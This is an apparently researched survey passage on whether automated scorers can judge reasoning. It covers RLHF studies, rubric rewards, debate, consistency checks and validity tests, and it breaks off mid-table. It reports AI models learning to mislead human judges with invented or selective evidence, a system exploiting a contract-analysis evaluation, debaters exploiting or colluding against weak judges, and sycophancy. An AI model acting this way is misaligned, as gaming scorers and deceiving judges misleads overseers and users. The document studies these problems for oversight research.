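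Even a single round can distort a measure of uplift. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the highest-scoring of ten drafts scores 1.9 points above average, of which 1.2 points are quality and 0.7 are error. If only the assisted group can produce and score ten drafts, the measured uplift will be 1.9 points when the true uplift is 1.2. The exam evidence makes the longer loop plausible, but how fast it would run with AI assistants is unknown.

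### Models trained on human approval

Writers and models can optimise for human judges in the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a scorer to imitate people's judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

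The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the questions, they trained the model against two scorers, one built from ratings of similar arguments and one from general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people checking code also tended to write a few simple tests.

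People then judged 250 outputs from each model without knowing which model had been through RLHF. The 35 people who judged the arguments were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per argument and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run it. The approval rates for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

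| | Arguments, specialised scorer | Arguments, general scorer | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Judges' overall error rate, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' overall error rate, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

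The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. Judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and used invented or selective evidence more convincingly. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the model misled people far less often.

#### Was the training realistic?

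In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. They found in the experiment's code that the scorers never saw the passage, so the scorers could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. It had little chance of learning to be correct, so it was left to raise its score by being persuasive.

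Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general scorer, a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. They did not repeat the human study or the training with the specialised scorer. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this and similar faults explained most of the programming result.

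*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that developers with less computing power often cut texts short. They also say they withheld the passage from the scorer because real judges rarely have time to check long sources.

These models did become better at convincing people of wrong answers, but the critique suggests that training rewarded persuasion because the scorer could not check the evidence and the model could not find the right answer. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to what would happen under well-designed training. However, many automated scorers cannot check the evidence either, because they receive a report without the sources it cites.

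Two other papers provide evidence independent of this experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In one test, about a marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

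### Training against rubrics and model judges

Developers now often train models against a language model that applies a rubric, hoping that specific criteria are harder to exploit than a general impression. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compared the two on the medical test HealthBench. A model trained on simple overall ratings scored 23.9%, while one trained on generated rubrics scored 35.9%. Giving the overall rater a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, about two thirds of the improvement, without a rubric. A model trained on rubrics generated without a reference answer scored barely higher, at 32.0%.

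Zhang and colleagues tried to make rubrics rank the best answers more accurately. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question, then compared pairs of excellent answers and added criteria that distinguished them. GPT-4.1-mini checked a small model's answers against these criteria while that model, Qwen3-8B-Base, was being trained. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 judged the trained model's answers better than those of a stronger version of Qwen3-8B, and the trained model's scores on two professional tests with rubrics written by experts.

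| Training | Health: wins | HealthBench score | Finance: wins | PRBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 0.17 | 5.8% | 0.17 |
| Copying a stronger model's answers | 25.8% | 0.30 | 26.0% | 0.22 |
| First version of the rubrics | 21.7% | 0.30 | 37.2% | 0.27 |
| Rubrics refined on varied, excellent answers | 34.4% | 0.35 | 49.6% | 0.30 |

The refined rubrics did best on every measure. Their wins are weak evidence of better answers, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used the same model for both tasks, to separate the effect of the rubrics from differences in judges' preferences. Scores on the professional tests, which are more independent, also improved.

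*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used a stricter check. Two judges from other model families rescored the final answers from 1 to 10, with a reference answer but no access to the training rubric. The gains remained positive on all the measures, so it is unlikely that the model had only learned to satisfy the wording of one rubric.

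None of these gains was measured by having experts read the trained models' answers blind. The results show that training against rubrics can produce improvements that other automated measures also detect, but not how much of the improvement an expert would see. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which reviews evidence of exploitation, is similarly cautious about the opposite conclusion. It cites a system that passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis test by exploiting the evaluation, compared with 68.1% in a clean run. This was a real evaluation failure, but it occurred in practice rather than in a controlled experiment, so it does not show how common such failures are.

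### Which countermeasures work

A developer can keep a second scorer hidden during training and use it only to check the results. If the training score rises and the hidden one does not, the model is probably exploiting the first scorer. The check reveals less when the two scorers make the same mistakes. Suppose their errors are equally large and correlate at 0.56, as the errors of three leading models did in the study by Hossain and colleagues. If the first scorer overrates its top choice from 100 essays by 1.1 points, the hidden scorer will overrate that essay by about 0.6 points, so the comparison exposes less than half of the inflation. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training never used the human judges' verdicts, so they were in effect hidden scorers, but the trained models still misled them.

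A hidden scorer also becomes less useful as people act on its scores. If a developer tries 50 versions of a model and releases the one that the hidden scorer rates highest, the developer has optimised for that scorer too.

Rotating several scorers makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one. Writers and models then optimise for roughly the average of the scorers, so rotation does not protect against errors the scorers share. Changing the scorer also makes this year's marks hard to compare with last year's, unless every scorer marks a common set of texts.

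Retraining addresses the problem more directly, because the scorer learns from the kind of work that the optimised model now produces. Gao and colleagues use their curve to predict the benefit of dividing the same amount of training into *k* rounds, with a freshly trained scorer for each:

extra gain = *b* × *d* × log *k*

In the earlier example, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, one long round to *d* = 7.4 brings no gain, while four shorter rounds would bring a gain of about 5.1. This prediction assumes that every new scorer is as good as the first and that distances add up across rounds. Using more rounds also doesn't remove the random errors that make any top-scoring essay look better than it is.

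Each round needs new judgements from people who can still tell good work from bad. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which improves rubrics by comparing experts' writing with a model's, found that weak judges could not tell the two apart and that the quality of the human examples mattered. The gap between the scores for human and model writing was widest for the best-written human papers, which suggests the rubrics measured more than signs of human authorship.

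Of these measures, only fresh expert checks do not rely on another scorer being right. The random audit described in the last section has to be repeated after optimisation, with extra cases from the top of the scale. If a funder accepts the top 2% of proposals by score, a random audit of 200 proposals will include only about four accepted ones, too few to show whether those proposals deserve their scores. During training, experts can judge samples at intervals, and the developer can stop if the scores keep rising but the experts' ratings do not.

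The experts need enough time and access to the sources. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, three minutes was too short to catch many of the wrong arguments. Giving the automated scorer the sources too removes one of the main reasons persuasion raised scores in that experiment.

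## Scoring reasoning that is harder than the scorer can do

Experts can catch a scorer's mistakes only if they can tell good reasoning from bad. As AI assistance improves, people will produce work that neither the scorer nor an expert could have produced, some of which neither can fully check. If the scorer passes a flawed argument and the experts miss the flaw too, their check will record no error. Even when experts can judge the work, a scorer no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of expert judgements needed by at most half.

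How soon this becomes a problem depends on the kind of work, because some reasoning is much easier to check than to produce.

### When checking is easier than producing

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes many attempts, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, with one multiplication. A formal proof may take months to write, yet a proof checker can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones without understanding the idea behind the proof. Looking up a cited fact is easier than discovering it, if the source is available.

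Even these checks cover only part of the reasoning. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what the author says. A correct calculation can still answer the wrong question, as the 25% in the flying-licence problem did.

Arguments about strategy or philosophy may be as hard to check as to write. For example, if a report argues that a government should delay a new technology for two years, a judge has to ask whether rival countries would also wait, what downsides the delay would have, and which other options the report has ignored. The report does not list its own omissions, so the judge has to think of them, and that is much of the work of writing a good report on the question.

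People can often recognise a good objection that they would not have thought of. Many readers who could not find the flaw in the is/ought argument about Aunt Dahlia can see it once someone explains that Premise 2 contains the moral claim. A judge may therefore be able to assess work beyond its own ability if it has help, such as a correct answer or a capable critic.

### Judges that cannot answer the question

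*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a scorer's judgements depend on whether it can answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the answers correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged the same answers.

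The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair.

| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Written by an expert | 0.92 | 0.83 |

With an expert's reference, GPT-4o judged the questions it had got wrong nearly as well as the others. Its main difficulty was therefore that it didn't know the right answer, and any extra difficulty in judging those questions mattered less. The smaller model Phi 4 did no better than chance on pairs from questions it had failed (a kappa of −0.08), but with an expert's reference its kappa rose to 0.75.

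The reference has to be correct, but an expert does not have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given expert-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers, which experts had verified. Without a reference, kappa was 0.46. When people introduced a mistake into the references, it fell to 0.21, lower than with no reference. The judges occasionally detected the mistake and overrode the reference, but usually did not.

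Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning.

These judges are now old, and newer models can probably answer more of the questions. But newer models are also given harder questions, and the same weakness is likely to reappear wherever a judge doesn't know enough to answer. Experts could supply the answers to these finance questions, but nobody has a reference answer to an unsolved research problem, and a contested argument may have several good answers.

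### Grading advanced proofs

Competition mathematics is a useful test of harder reasoning because experts can still judge it confidently. Human judges who marked model-written proofs for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) flagged fewer than 3% of them as uncertain.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors, such as using a lemma without justification, into reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This produced 48 solutions that deserved marks ranging from 0 to 7. Two experts marked these solutions and agreed to within one point on 85% of them. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76.

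Even with the reference solution and the marking scheme, none of the models reached 0.70, which the researchers treat as a minimum for automated marking. Without either, the best model reached only 0.53, because it had to work out a solution as well as mark one. The models also differed in leniency. With both, Kimi K2.5 marked on average 2.15 points too high and Gemini 3 Pro 1.38 points too high, while DeepSeek V4 Flash marked 0.62 points too low.

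A reference solution helps a judge only if the judge can follow it. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed better with the experts without the extra material, apparently because they could not follow the reference solution and invented content instead. Judges could often compare final answers in the finance questions, but a proof has no final number, so the judge has to understand the argument.

Ospanov and colleagues improved some graders by changing the procedure. The model first writes a case for each possible mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair these cases are, focusing on the most promising marks. Gemini 3 Pro's best agreement from a majority vote of 16 ordinary attempts was 0.46, and the new procedure raised it to 0.63. Qwen3.5-27B rose from 0.41 to 0.57, but DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed at 0.66. The procedure compares each case with a reference proof, so it cannot be used where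 none exists.

These figures are rough because they come from only 48 solutions. The solutions are also altered copies of the reference, which probably makes them easier to compare with it than an original proof would be. However, the strongest current models, which are not among the graders named here, might do better.

Other studies suggest that automated graders are better at comparing models than at judging individual proofs. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built a grader that had reference solutions and marking schemes. Its marks differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points on the same scale of 0 to 7. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls a similar grader a reasonable proxy for experts but still uses experts' marks for its main results.

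In *MathNet* (2026), four automated graders ranked models in broadly the same order as experts, but their scores varied widely. On 35 problems, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 between 31% and 72%. Their average, 46%, was almost the same as the experts' 47%. That close match was partly luck, because in one of the tests of GPT-5 all four graders scored it above the experts' 77%, averaging 87%.

### Debate before a weaker judge

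If nobody can supply a reference answer, another model might help by pointing out flaws in the reasoning. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides between them. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

In an ideal debate, the judge has to check very little. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and one debater says it contains a mistake. The debaters first settle which half contains the disputed step, then which quarter, and so on. After ten rounds, one step is left, and the judge can check it without reading the rest. This works only if the critic knows where the mistake is.

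Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles everyday use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. It also notes that in earlier consultancies with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

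#### Debates about a hidden text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used questions about science-fiction stories, each with two possible answers. The debaters could read the story but the judges could not, which made the debaters the experts. They argued for three rounds, and a tool marked their quotations as verified if they matched the story. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

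| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the speakers more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The judge became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Debaters had an advantage when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their persuasiveness.

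However, the format favoured the truth, because debaters could prove what the story said and the judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations. Few disputes about strategy or philosophy can be settled by quoting a document.

#### Debates in which the judge sees the task

In a second 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones about maths, coding, logic and images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks than in the hidden-text experiments. Without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered on its own. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from giving the judge missing evidence rather than helping it reason.

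Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see the whole task. A stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer without a critic. It never had to defend an assigned answer that it thought was wrong, a requirement that had made consultancy look worse in some earlier experiments.

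Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the judges improved by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, although one of these gains was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. The judges improved mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. In one of these pairings, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the model it judged could solve 62.5%. A good critique can therefore help a judge assess answers that it could not have produced.

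In the other two pairings, debate had no measurable effect. The critic there was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often repeated the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing. One independent critique gave most of the benefit at a lower cost.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and all the tasks had answers that a program could check. Researchers could therefore measure whether the critic was better than the judge. For an open-ended argument, they would need experts to make that comparison, and even the experts might not be able to tell.

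#### Debates about unfamiliar claims

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text, using claims about science and technology that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and 507 human participants chose between two claims before and after reading the debate. One pair of claims concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic.

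Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is only 53 correct judgements out of 92, and people who guessed would do at least that well nearly one time in ten. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%.

Language models benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so these results are weak evidence about questions beyond those models' ability.

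The researchers also put true or false beliefs into the judges' instructions. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true, but fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. The debate seems to have given this judge more reasons for what it already believed. Some other models partly corrected their false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, for example, rose from 4% to 20%.

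#### Does the more persuasive side tend to be right?

It did in the debates about hidden stories. The evidence from Carro and colleagues is more mixed, and it comes from discussions between judges after the debate, not from the debaters. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer switched to the correct one only 17.7% of the time.

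The pattern reversed when the panels contained different models, although the reversal was statistically clear only in panels of seven. In those panels, judges in a correct minority changed their minds 11% of the time and those in a mistaken minority 28%. The researchers point out that models with false instructions may simply have held to them more firmly, so the result for identical judges may not mean that false arguments are more convincing.

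Debate may also work differently when developers use it to train models. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate can reduce exploitation of the scorer, compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. They also cite another 2026 study, in which training through debate improved mathematical reasoning but taught the debaters to exploit a weaker judge.

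A larger gap in ability makes oversight harder. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debate with three other ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Elasky and colleagues report that debate did best for a given gap in strength, but that success rates fell for all four methods as the stronger system improved. The paper also warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Even without cooperating, two similar models may miss the same flaw, since models increasingly make the same errors.

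### Breaking an argument into checkable claims

A scorer that cannot assess a whole report may still be able to check its parts. A program could list the report's claims, compare each one with a source or a calculation, and combine the results. This can catch invented references, wrong figures and misquoted documents, even if the scorer could not have written the report.

Checking claims one at a time can miss a flaw in how they fit together. Suppose a report cites four documents as evidence of a secret weapons programme, and a checker confirms that it quotes all four correctly. If all four documents relied on the same informant, the report has only one independent piece of evidence. The intelligence that rested on the informant known as Curveball had this weakness.

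Another report might argue that a plan will probably succeed because each of its five stages has an 80% chance of success. A checker may find all five estimates reasonable. But if every stage has to succeed and the stages are independent, the plan's chance of success is only about 33% (0.8⁵).

A better checklist would treat the links between claims as claims too. Someone would then have to check the step from "each stage is likely to succeed" to "the plan is likely to succeed". But the number of possible links grows quickly. Twenty claims form 190 pairs, and checking every pair can still miss a contradiction among three claims. For example, any two of the statements "Anna or Ben took the money", "Anna did not take it" and "Ben did not take it" can be true together, but all three cannot. A checklist of claims will also omit any important objection that the report never mentions, unless the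 checker thinks of it.

Separate checks can also give too much credit for work that rests on an earlier mistake. Ospanov and colleagues penalised errors in fundamental steps more heavily, because a gap there usually loses points under other criteria too. In *RealMath-Eval*, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro gave credit for later steps that depended on the wrong trigonometric function.

Long arguments are also hard to check. If one of 200 steps is false, checking 20 at random will find it only 10% of the time. Debate is meant to direct the judge to that step, but a critic may have good reason to think the conclusion is false without being able to say where the argument goes wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Elasky and colleagues describe a theoretical form of debate intended to reduce it, but their experiments did not test that design.

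### What consistency checks can show

Consistency checks test whether a model's answers conflict, so they work even when nobody knows the right answer. In ACCoRD, the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, Cooper and colleagues check whether answers follow rules such as "A and B" being no more probable than A alone. They ask separate copies of a model for the two probabilities, so the model cannot adjust one answer to fit the other.

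ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, some about probabilities and others about preferences. Models generated the constraints, and the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved, because a badly written one could penalise a model for reasonable answers.

A failed consistency check can show the minimum size of an error. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its denial a probability of 0.5, the two add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Whatever the correct probabilities are, the two answers must be wrong by at least 0.2 in total. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that people should not, by default, trust the model's reasoning about those questions.

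Passing the consistency checks does not limit how wrong a model can be. A model that answered 50% to every question would satisfy both constraints, and so would one that derived detailed, coherent probabilities from a false theory. A scorer that ranked essays by length would also be perfectly consistent. When there are no reference ratings, consistency checks can help rule out bad scorers, but they cannot identify a good one.

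## Tests that would show a scorer tracks reasoning quality

A consistency check compares a scorer only with itself, so researchers need outside evidence to show that its scores measure reasoning quality. They usually rely on agreement with experts, but there is no accepted correlation or kappa threshold for deciding that a scorer can replace a person.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid setting such a threshold. They compare the scorer with the realistic alternative, which is hiring another annotator, meaning a person who rates items for research. Their test needs at least three people who have rated a random sample of items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. It has six steps:

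1. Leave out one rater, say Anna, and use the other raters' judgements as the standard.
2. For each item, measure how closely Anna matches the others and how closely the scorer does.
3. Work out the share of items on which the scorer did at least as well as Anna, and the share on which Anna did at least as well as the scorer. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from Anna's share, because the scorer is much cheaper. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
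5. Test whether the scorer's share is significantly higher than Anna's reduced share.
6. Repeat this for every rater, correct for the number of tests, and calculate the winning rate, which is the share of raters the scorer beat. The scorer passes if the winning rate is at least one half.

For samples of 30 items or more, step 5 uses a paired t-test:

t = (Anna's share − scorer's share − ε) / (*s* / √*n*)

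Here *n* is the number of items and *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. A more negative *t* is stronger evidence for the scorer.

Suppose three experts have judged 100 arguments. The scorer matches the other two experts better than Anna does on 14 arguments, Anna matches them better on 20, and they tie on 66. Counting ties for both, the scorer does at least as well on 80% of the arguments and Anna on 86%. The scorer is 6 points behind and the allowance for experts is 20, so *t* is −2.4 and *p* is about 0.009. If the results for the other two experts are similar, the scorer beats all three and passes. With the 10-point allowance for crowd workers, the same figures would give a *p* of about 0.25 and the scorer would fail.

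A scorer can therefore pass while performing somewhat worse than the people it replaces. It can fall further behind experts than behind crowd workers and still pass, because the allowance depends on how much the people cost. Calderon and colleagues accept any allowance that researchers can justify, and they give the seriousness of a mistake as one reason to choose a different value.

#### Results on ten datasets

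Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the datasets contained images, which only four of the models could process. The table shows how many models passed when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Task | Human raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
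| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| How articles frame climate change | 4 trained raters | 5 of 6 |
| Relationships between pairs of words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts for AI models | 13 trained raters | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support in chatbot replies | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained raters | 2 of 4 |
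| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of model-written summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Which of two chatbot conversations is better | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

Models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations. They did best on simple labelling, and no model passed on two of the three expert-rated datasets, even though the test makes the largest allowance for expert ratings. When the researchers added four worked examples to the prompt, two models passed on the summaries. At least one model had then passed on nine datasets, which was every dataset except MT-Bench, the set of chatbot conversations. On average, only two of MT-Bench's three experts had rated each item, so the test may have had too little data to detect a good scorer.

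When nearly all the work deserves full marks, a scorer can pass by giving them to almost everything, even if it cannot find the exceptions. The experts gave 89% of the summaries the top mark for consistency. Mistral, one of the weakest models, also gave mostly top marks and passed on this criterion, although its marks for the summaries as a whole had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. The other models gave the top mark for consistency only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare marks in such cases.

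#### A version for larger pools of raters

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for datasets in which different people rated different items. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the scorer's rating and measures the change in Krippendorff's alpha. The scorer passes if researchers can be confident that the replacement increases the raters' disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if the human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and must stay below 0.66, so alpha must stay above 0.34.

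Models prompted to reason step by step passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when the best of up to five prompting methods was counted for each model. Some of that increase may be luck, because each model had several chances to pass. On a dataset about persuasiveness, none of the 11 models passed with the step-by-step prompt. Replacing one human rating with a model's rating lowered alpha from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18.

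Omar and colleagues also used simulations to find out when a pass becomes meaningless. A scorer that answered at random began to pass when the human raters' alpha was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. The law students who marked thoroughness in the European Court study had an alpha of 0.09, so a poor scorer could pass against them.

#### Why a scorer with the experts' biases can pass

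Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal scorer under their test always gives the raters' majority verdict or, for numerical marks, their average, so it is wrong whenever that verdict or average is wrong.

Suppose three experts each judge 100 arguments. All three approve the same 20 polished but flawed arguments and judge the other 80 correctly. A scorer that makes the same 20 mistakes agrees with every expert on every argument, so it passes with a perfect result. If a scorer instead catches all 20 flaws, it agrees with the experts on only 80 arguments and fails, because being 20 percentage points behind each expert uses up the whole allowance.

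The test works better where people's mistakes have little in common. Omar and colleagues checked this using photographs of objects with known labels, which people identified correctly 94% of the time. The test passed eight of the nine model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But they acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors a scorer shares with people. Such errors are a bigger concern for arguments than for photographs, because polished writing could mislead several experts in the same way.

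### Agreement is one kind of validity

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that people adopted automated scorers before anyone had properly tested their validity. They use a social science framework that distinguishes seven kinds of validity. The table applies this framework to a scorer of reasoning.

| Kind of validity | What it would mean for a scorer of reasoning |
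|---|---|
| Face | The scores look plausible to people who know the subject. |
| Content | The scores cover everything that makes reasoning good, including whether it deals with the main objections. |
| Convergent | The scores rise and fall with experts' marks. |
| Discriminant | The scores do not also measure something else, such as fluency. |
| Predictive | High-scoring arguments lead to correct answers more often. |
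| Hypothesis | The scores fit what researchers already know, such as that removing key evidence weakens an argument. |
| Consequential | Using the scores has acceptable effects, such as not teaching students to pad their essays. |

Early studies of automated scorers mostly tested convergent validity, as does the Alternative Annotator Test. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human marks may be poor, and that studies often change what they are measuring. For the summaries in the table of ten datasets, the original raters compared five summaries at a time and marked fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies of automated scorers used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, or compared two summaries. Some also changed the definition of fluency or left it out. A correlation between human and automated marks is hard to interpret when the two were produced under different instructions.

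Discriminant validity matters most for telling reasoning from presentation. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that models confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, and that adding an apology to an unsafe text can make an automated safety judge classify it as harmless. Theirs is a position paper with no new experiments, and its main examples are summaries, data labelling and safety. They make a good case that the evidence for validity is thin, but they do not show that a well-tested scorer of arguments would fail.

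### When several ratings are defensible

Agreement can also mislead when an argument has no single correct rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a person who must choose one rating may consider others equally reasonable. They model each choice as depending on which ratings the person considers reasonable, lapses of attention, and how the person chooses among reasonable ratings. A scorer should match people on which ratings they consider reasonable, but the usual data don't separate these three influences.

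Suppose 100 experts must call an argument either "sound" or "unsound". Forty think only "sound" is defensible. The other 60 think either answer is defensible, but 48 of them choose "unsound" to be cautious. All 100 experts would accept "sound" and only 60 would accept "unsound", but the vote is 52 to 48. If scorers are judged by how many experts' votes they match, one that answers "unsound" will seem almost as good as one that answers "sound".

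Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. They tested this on five commercial models that rated the toxicity of text. The model that common validation methods would select performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. Judging toxicity is very different from judging an argument, so the difference may not be as large for scorers of reasoning.

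The method would still have been useful in the Thai bar exam, where one examiner marked three answers much lower than the other two examiners did. If each had given a range of defensible marks, the researchers would know whether the strict examiner thought the higher marks were wrong or merely generous. But wide ranges make the test easier to pass. If experts would accept anything from 2 to 8, a scorer that gives every answer a 5 will always pass. Researchers should therefore also report how often a scorer that gives every answer the same mark would pass.

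### Problems with hidden answers

Researchers can test a scorer on problems with known answers, so that they don't depend on experts' verdicts. They collect several arguments about each problem, hide the answers from the scorer, and check how often it gives the higher score to the argument with the more accurate conclusion. A scorer that copies experts' mistakes will do badly on problems that experts usually get wrong.

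The forced-choice study by Marcoci and colleagues is a good model for such tests because its raters did not know which answers were right. The researchers used a second external sign of quality, the size of the team that wrote each rationale, since larger groups usually solve problems better. Novices preferred the larger team's rationale up to 82% of the time and experts up to 85%.

A scorer can do well on hidden answers without following the reasoning. For example, Marcoci and colleagues' word-counting regression tracked accuracy on familiar problems. A capable model might also solve the problem itself and give high scores to arguments that reach the same answer, but this would not help with problems it cannot solve. Researchers should therefore report results separately for problems the scorer can and cannot solve, as Krumdick and colleagues did for their finance questions.

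The problems should also be new. Chehbouni and colleagues note that researchers mostly validate scorers on public benchmarks, which models may have memorised. Forecasting questions avoid this because nobody knows the answer when the scorer marks the arguments. But good reasoning can lead to a wrong forecast, so researchers would need many questions to learn much from the outcomes.

### The paired test

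Researchers can directly test whether a scorer's ratings reflect reasoning or presentation by varying the two separately. They write four versions of the same argument: sound and plain, sound and polished, flawed and plain, and flawed and polished.

For the flying-licence problem, for example, the sound versions would give the correct argument for 67%, and the flawed versions would give the mistaken argument for 25%. The plain versions would give the argument in a few lines, while the polished versions would define their terms, set out the formula and state the conclusion confidently.

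Suppose the scorer gives these average marks out of 100:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70 | 80 |
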